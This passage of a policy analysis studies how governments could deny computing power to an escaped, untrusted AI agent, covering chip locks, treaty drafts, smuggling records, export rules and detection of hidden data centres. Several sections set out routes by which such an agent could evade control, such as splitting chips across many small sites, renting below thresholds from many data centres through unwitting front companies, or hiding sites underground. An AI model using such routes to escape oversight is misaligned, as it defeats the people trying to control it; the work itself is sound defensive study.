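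Other designs limit how chips work together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that chips could connect only to others on an approved list and need explicit permission to switch from running models to training them. These limits would make it hard for an agent to train a successor, but would do much less to stop it from running many copies of itself, which could cooperate over ordinary connections.

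Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a more general device, a separate processor next to the AI chip that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A sealed enclosure could protect both the processor and the chip, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a version for location checks would take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Engineers have also proposed putting thousands of separate licence checks inside each future chip, so that an attacker could not remove the lock by attacking a single point.

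All these locks depend on the factory having built the chip as designed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check this, from design through fabrication, and concludes that none gives enough protection alone. Such checks will matter more if the AI systems that help design chips are untrusted.

### MIRI's agreement: gather the chips

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that doesn't depend on better on-chip locks. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would bring most of the world's AI chips into monitored buildings.

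The rules would apply to any group of chips in one place, or on one fast network, with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition certified its destruction. Monitoring of new chips would start in the fab, and any fab that could not be monitored would have to stop making them.

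The treaty would also limit training. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Larger runs would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. The 16-chip rule follows from these limits, because 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

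At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work operators had reported. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

MIRI's team would accept remote monitoring if it were secure. In late 2025, they thought on-chip mechanisms were two to five years away from being able to resist a capable state that feared exposure. Replacing the world's chips with secure ones might then take another four years, though they hoped retrofitting could take one or two.

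Finding the chips would also take time. Under the draft, authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year, and authorities would never register every chip. The rule would cover an escaped copy's few dozen chips, but authorities might take two years to find them.

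Better software would undermine the 16-chip limit. In the treaty's 2026 conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to drop below a single chip after about two and a half years, or about a year and a half at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient general-purpose AI. This ban is probably its most controversial part, but the chip rules would not last without it.

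The treaty is much better suited to preventing an untrusted superintelligent agent than to containing one. Its drafters say it is far easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 they added that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That is far less reassuring now that METR has found that AI probably explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

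### Compute security: chips as fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Trusted companies could skip the licence but would still have to report every resale or move. Enforcement officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips.

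Firmware would add a second layer. A chip that detected it was in the wrong country could limit its functions or shut down, and all chips would need periodic authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the number of working chips that reach the wrong people, though they don't expect perfect security. They expect the locks to improve as newer chips replace older ones.

Comparing chips to uranium is useful because both come from rare and complicated facilities, and a larger quantity of either does more. But customers can rent chips and use them over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also shrinks severalfold every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. A chip regime as strict as the nuclear one would therefore give less protection, and would need constant tightening to maintain even that.

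The two plans also target different actors. Hendrycks and colleagues intend compute security to stop terrorists and small rogue states. They rely on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" to restrain great powers, with states deterring one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. MIRI's treaty would bind the great powers and every company in their territory.

| | MIRI's agreement | Hendrycks and colleagues |
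|---|---|---|
| Main target | Anyone who could build superintelligence | Terrorists and small rogue states |
| Rival great powers | Inspect each other's sites | Threaten to sabotage each other's projects |
| Chips covered | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | High-end chips, through licensed sales |
| Main control | Monitored sites and limits on training | Tracking, inspections and firmware locks |

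Neither plan addresses the case where an AI agent holds the chips. MIRI's plan would still be the more useful of the two against such an agent, because chips in a known building are easier to disconnect. Compute security would make it harder for an escaped agent to buy hardware through a front company, but would do little against an agent already working inside a licensed data centre.

### Compute outside the register

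Exporters' records no longer show where some chips are. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is roughly 0.6% to 6% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips could run between 2,500 and 25,000 copies of a model that needs 40 chips per copy.

Chips that customers have already bought legally are a larger problem for any scheme that starts with new production. Owners can refuse a firmware update, although manufacturers could encourage them to accept it by bundling tracking with security patches. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up less than 6% of the total in three years. That share would be small enough for some relative caps, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored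 chips, which would hardly fall until the chips wore out.

Older models are also harder to track. Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's latest three generations of data-centre chips, and only the newest two can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. Alpay and Alpay's test on a V100, which is older than all three, suggests that defenders could check roughly where such chips are if the owners cooperated.

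There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the world's usable AI compute is in consumer graphics cards. These cards are weaker than data-centre chips and have less memory, but people own many of them. MIRI's definition would include them once they formed a large enough cluster. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of about 40 would reach the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Authorities would struggle to find such a cluster in someone's basement. Cards scattered across many homes are poorly suited to training large models because their connections are slow, but an agent small enough to fit on a single card would not need a fast connection.

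### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require tracking for exported chips under the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

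The act is close to becoming law. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate added it and two related measures to its version of the annual defence bill, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed them as of November. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

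The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies in allied countries. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That argument became harder to make once Nvidia required its own tracking software abroad.

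According to Eastland, exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies might be able to comply without any location check on the chip. The requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where Colossus 2 and many of the other largest AI data centres are.

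## The record of enforcement: chip smuggling and rented compute

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022. Its export controls are the best available test of whether anyone can deny compute to a determined and well-funded party, although it has not applied them consistently. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it lifted the restriction. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of a stronger chip, the H200, case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Some chips therefore reached China with the government's permission. The controls are also meant mainly to slow Chinese AI companies, whereas defenders might need to keep an untrusted agent from getting more than a few chips.

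### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI worked from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and scaled them up for smuggling that nobody had noticed, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the sales of each and got about 700,000. (The combined estimate is close to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails.)

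The weakest input is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The vendor figures aren't much better. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, but considered the sellers' stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS.

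Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, although countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons.

Nobody seems to know how many smuggling attempts failed, so we can't tell from the record what fraction the authorities stop. But the controls would have been far too loose to enforce the illustrative 1% cap in the theory section, since smugglers alone probably got about 3%.

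### How the schemes came to light

In the largest case, US prosecutors indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro and arrested an executive. They allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 80,000 chips, to a front company that sent most of it on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025 alone. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the case became public. Prosecutors say the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which an inspector might have noticed. The charges were still unproven when Epoch AI described them in April 2026.

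The Hao Global case was much smaller but ended in a plea deal, under which 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China.

Journalists exposed the possible diversion of chips at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. A chip register would make it routine to compare purchases with stock, and might have revealed the gap when it was much smaller.

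Inspections don't always help. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia to check the installation, but Epoch AI still includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling.

Export violations can take years to punish. In February 2026 BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, but the Chinese customer had received the machines about four years earlier.

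Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, and that one arrest can expose many earlier deals. This helps deter companies that expect to stay in business, but it would do little to contain an agent that needed its chips for only a few months.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting them abroad. A 2023 rule banned exports to other countries for entities headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

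ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. This concentration should make enforcement easier, although Epoch AI's tracking would probably miss many small sites.

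The United States acted against this trade with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to data centres that sell "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt from the country requirement, but the exporter must report each sale.

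"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that also accounts for the precision of its calculations. According to the National Law Review, 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Because the limit is based on performance, a customer can't avoid it by switching to fewer, faster chips. But the limit is about 47 times the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would cover.

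The text also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently rent chips in Virginia. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see. One company, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest Johor sites, according to ChinaTalk. If BIS interprets this exemption broadly, much of the compute at those sites could be exempt.

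Enforcement is also uncertain. BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and ChinaTalk doubts that BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, will apply it firmly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over such services, so a company could plausibly challenge the rule in court.

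### What cloud companies must now know

Chip suppliers must now obtain the results of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule for resource denial, because it discourages suppliers from staying ignorant.

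The checks also have to extend beyond the company that signs the contract. A customer in an unrestricted country is covered if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Data centres that are linked to operate as a single pool have their capacity counted together, even if the link is only digital. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS now interprets its 2023 rule to cover any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute.

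*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence for chips it already owns if it later starts selling a restricted company more compute than the limit allows. Data centres that were already selling above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Katten advises operators to add up each customer group's compute across linked sites, ask what customers will use it for, and write audit and termination rights into their contracts.

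Approved buyers inside China face similar demands. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, described in the Federal Register, a buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list those from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Nvidia has set a cruder test, telling data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

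These checks would find an AI agent only by accident. They are meant to establish who owns a customer and where its parent company is based. An agent's front company could have real American owners who believed they were running an ordinary business. To find the agent, a cloud company would have to learn who decides what the machines do. Counting related accounts together and checking who is behind the direct customer would still be useful, whatever kind of customer a regulator wanted to exclude.

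### What denial achieved

The rule seems to be having an effect already. Moonshot, a Beijing company that rents computing power to train its Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source said capacity inside China could not make up the loss. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Even before the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

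The doubling is Moonshot's internal forecast, not a measured effect. It assumes a complete cut-off and is known only through one unnamed person. American AI companies have also become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports that these safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, and have partly caused the delay of a flagship model from its rival Z.AI. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the blocking of distillation to affect some labs before the loss of compute does, but expects the loss of compute to matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models.

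ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China's frontier compute in reaching a given level. By the model's estimate, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require the rule to stop roughly half. The model covers only compute, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be smaller.

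That gap was already fairly small. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the best American ones, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute, including what it rents, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world total. China has stayed within months of the frontier with that share, helped by published research and probably by distillation. The whole gap can't be attributed to the controls, since China might have trailed without them.

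When a supply is cut off, buyers also look for substitutes, and the quickest is another source of the same chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the roughly three months of H20 restrictions in 2025, and demand on the grey market seemed to fall once the restrictions ended. Moonshot is now trying to rent more compute in Europe.

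Chinese chips are a slower substitute. Tencent and Alibaba executives expect Chinese labs to rely on them more, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, and Z.AI and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and called 2027 a critical year for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire argued in 2025 that Huawei's plans showed its chips had nearly stopped improving, probably because its manufacturing technology had stopped advancing. Huawei's best chip at the time was slightly worse than an H100 on paper, and probably quite a bit worse in practice.

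An AI agent can't easily found a chip industry, so better software may be its more important substitute for the chips it is denied. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models at least about three times as large. Moonshot credits its recent gains to changes in its models' architecture. A shortage of chips may have encouraged this work, but both companies had good reasons to make their models cheaper anyway.

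Denial has had much less effect on companies that only use AI. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told AFP (in The Straits Times) that the impact on firms building applications had been minimal because few of them train their own models. An escaped agent is in a similar position, since it already has a trained model and needs compute mainly to run it.

### How far the record carries over to AI agents

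The enforcement record is good evidence of what it takes to buy controlled chips. Every known diversion case in Epoch AI's study involved middlemen, and large buyers need premises that could plausibly house the chips. An AI agent that wanted its own hardware would also need middlemen, premises and money.

Export controls made chips more expensive and harder to get in bulk, but they didn't come close to keeping a few dozen from a buyer with a few million dollars. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found that many Chinese sellers had dozens of chips each month, so the 40 or so needed to run one copy of a frontier model would be an ordinary purchase. In one reported case, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of around $50 million resold for $103 million. At that price, 40 chips cost about $2 million.

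China also has advantages that an agent might lack. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and Chinese companies have lawful income and can openly run data centres there. An agent that every government opposed would have no country where it could operate openly. Such cooperation between governments is hypothetical, however, and one state might shelter an agent that was useful to it.

No smuggling case in this record involves an AI buyer, so the claim that an agent would act faster than people rests on argument. The rule gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence, and exporters report exempt sales monthly. An agent renting chips online could do a lot in that time. Its speed would help less if it bought hardware, because someone would still have to ship the chips, install them and connect the power.

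The text of the rule supports the worry that an agent could run many fronts at once. If regulators applied the same limit to AI agents, one that rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated data centres would have 14,000 chips without exceeding the limit anywhere. That is enough for about 350 copies of itself, which wouldn't need to be in one place. Regulators might treat the sites as linked if the copies shared work, but they would first have to discover that the 20 customers were the same agent. The crackdown could make this easier for a while. It has left data centres in the region with spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, and an operator with idle chips has less reason to turn away a customer who seems acceptable.

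It is uncertain whether people who don't know whom they are working for would make better accomplices than people who do. They couldn't identify the agent to investigators, and they wouldn't seek a plea deal for a crime they didn't know about. But they would have no reason to lie to an inspector or hide an unusual order from a colleague, and the agent couldn't tell them what to conceal without making them suspicious.

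## Energy and hidden sites: what can be seen and what can be switched off

Chips that slip past export controls still need electricity to run. Their power demand can reveal where they are, and whoever supplies the power can cut it off. Smaller sites are harder to find and to cut off.

### How much power a hidden cluster draws

Suppose an accomplice has put 10,000 AI chips in one building. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, the building draws 14 megawatts. That is a reasonable round figure for H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 of them at about 130 megawatts, while Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate 150 megawatts. The formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* give a higher figure:

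power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × PUE.

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's total power to the power used by its computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. With both factors applied to Sastry and colleagues' server figure of 1.275 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s would draw 17 to 20 megawatts.

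Colossus 2's computing hardware draws nearly 90 times as much power as the 14-megawatt building. But many industrial customers use more than 14 megawatts. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. A utility would notice a new 14-megawatt customer, but it couldn't tell from the size of the load that the customer was running AI.

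Newer chips draw more power each but do much more work. The B200 chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers draw about 1.2 kilowatts each, or 2.1 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the hardware. Ten thousand of them need 21 megawatts before cooling but do the work of about 25,000 H100s.

The power needed for a given amount of compute depends heavily on the chips, as estimates for real sites show. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives 237 megawatts of computing hardware for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects that to fall to 4.4 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, as Google installs newer chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), on a site in Inner Mongolia, gives 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 21 megawatts per 10,000. At these rates, a hidden cluster of Huawei chips would draw nearly twice as much power as Google's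 current mix for the same compute.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year in its dataset. At that rate, a building that can draw only 10 megawatts without attracting attention could hold 2.4 times as much compute after three years. If software also improved sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, the building's effective compute would grow about eightfold a year without drawing more power.

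### Where a site stops standing out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest site that can be reliably detected draws about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. The estimate rests mainly on cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

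A one-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The table also shows how many copies each site could run at 40 chips per copy.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Copies of the agent | Typical cooling | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 250 | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
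| 1,000 | 1 MW | 25 | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2 | Packaged air conditioners | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last column understates the difficulty, because a searcher must also rule out other kinds of building. In the United States alone, a steady 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one test of a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. But the test didn't involve owners who were trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden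 sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A site with ten thousand H100s, which is near the limit of detection, could train a successor as well as run copies, if the agent had the data and the skill. At the speed per chip that MIRI's team assumed for its 16-chip rule, the chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train.

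### How outsiders find data centres

To find a data centre, Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database, then looks for the site in satellite images. Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

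Researchers can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The model is less accurate when researchers misidentify the equipment. It gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

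Permits are another good source of information. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may list the generators, the owner and the planned buildings. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, since permits and company publications aren't reliable enough on their own.

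By early December 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This is impressive for a small research group using mostly public sources. But most of the sites belong to companies that announce them, and the group acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Even some large sites are hard to assess from above. For example, a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside.

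Purchase records also narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, and inspecting known data centres for hidden rooms.

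People who work at a site may also reveal it. If each worker had an independent 2% chance of exposing the site in a given year, a site with 100 workers would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and a site with five workers would have a 10% chance. The 2% is invented, but at any such rate, informants are less likely to expose a site with fewer workers. An agent that manages its own computers may need only someone to replace broken parts.

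### Underground, underwater and split up

An owner who expects satellite surveillance can build underground or inside an existing factory. The site must still release waste heat, and sensors that detect vibrations from pumps and fans could confirm a suspicion. These sensors would have to be close to the site, so investigators would first need a good idea of where it is. Damping could also weaken the vibrations. Intercepting network traffic helps little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

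Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Cold water would make cooling easy, and submarine cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule.

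Building an underwater site would be conspicuous too. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require pressure vessels similar to those the site would need, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. Once the site is running, thermal cameras would probably find it only in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

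The objection about repairs applies much less to running an agent than to training one, because a broken chip would stop one copy instead of interrupting a training run across the whole cluster. Microsoft's experimental Natick capsule held 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed. It could draw 240 kilowatts, enough to power about 170 AI chips, which could run four copies of the agent. But AI chips may be less reliable than the ordinary servers Microsoft used, and such a capsule would still depend on a cable to the shore.

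Splitting up the hardware is probably easier than any of this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an evader who collects thousands of chips in small groups, each below the reporting threshold. Ten thousand chips in groups of 16 would make 625 sites, each drawing about 22 kilowatts, as much as about 18 American homes. MIRI's treaty would limit unmonitored connections between such groups to 25 gigabits per second, to stop them from jointly training a dangerous model. But separate copies of an agent could cooperate by exchanging messages over much slower connections.

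### The odds for a covert project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, seems to give the most detailed estimate of a covert project's chances. In it, the United States and China agree to move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can monitor. The scenario considers what would happen if China cheated by diverting chips for a year before the agreement.

If both governments acted competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to an 80% range that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median, before allowing for later detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about the size of Colossus 2 today, but the world would have far more compute by the time the agreement started.

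Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Another passage, quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

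These odds would be much worse for defenders facing a superintelligent agent that already exists. A covert project would need the decade to develop one, but an escaped agent would skip that step. The estimate also combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of making fast progress, so it gives no separate figure for detection. One reader of the scenario objected that China might gain from cheating even if it had little chance of winning, because the agreement would slow the United States anyway. An agent could likewise benefit from a hidden site that only kept it running.

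### What illegal crypto miners have shown

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the closest real case of large-scale hidden computing. Malaysia's energy ministry reported in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal mining at 13,827 premises. If the electricity was worth 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the miners took an average of about 200 megawatts, enough to power nearly 150,000 AI chips.

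The average cryptocurrency mine found in Malaysia stole about 330,000 ringgit's worth of electricity. At the same price, that much electricity would run the 40 chips of one frontier model for about a year and a half. A typical mine was therefore on the scale that an escaped copy would need. Investigators found almost 14,000 of these mines in under six years, which is encouraging for defenders, although the number they missed is unknown.

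The miners were stealing electricity, which gave investigators an advantage they might not have against an AI agent. A utility can detect theft by comparing the power flowing into a neighbourhood with the amount billed to customers. Police also used drones with thermal cameras, according to Bloomberg, while miners put up heat shields and moved between empty shops and houses. An agent with money could pay for its electricity. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, 56 kilowatts costs about $49,000 a year, far less than the roughly $2 million that 40 smuggled chips might cost.

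The ministry's totals don't show how long each mine ran before its discovery or how many reopened elsewhere. China's experience suggests reopening can be common. After the government banned mining in 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded no Bitcoin mining there in July and August. By September, China's share of the world total was back up to about 22%, which probably represented more than two gigawatts. Some miners may never have stopped, and only disguised their location at first. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which users can fake, but it suggests even a powerful state struggles to eliminate computing that people can split among many small sites.

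### Who can disconnect a large user

A local utility can physically disconnect almost any customer on its grid, but it normally needs a legal reason, such as unpaid bills, theft or danger to the network. Grid operators can also order emergency cuts to prevent a wider blackout.

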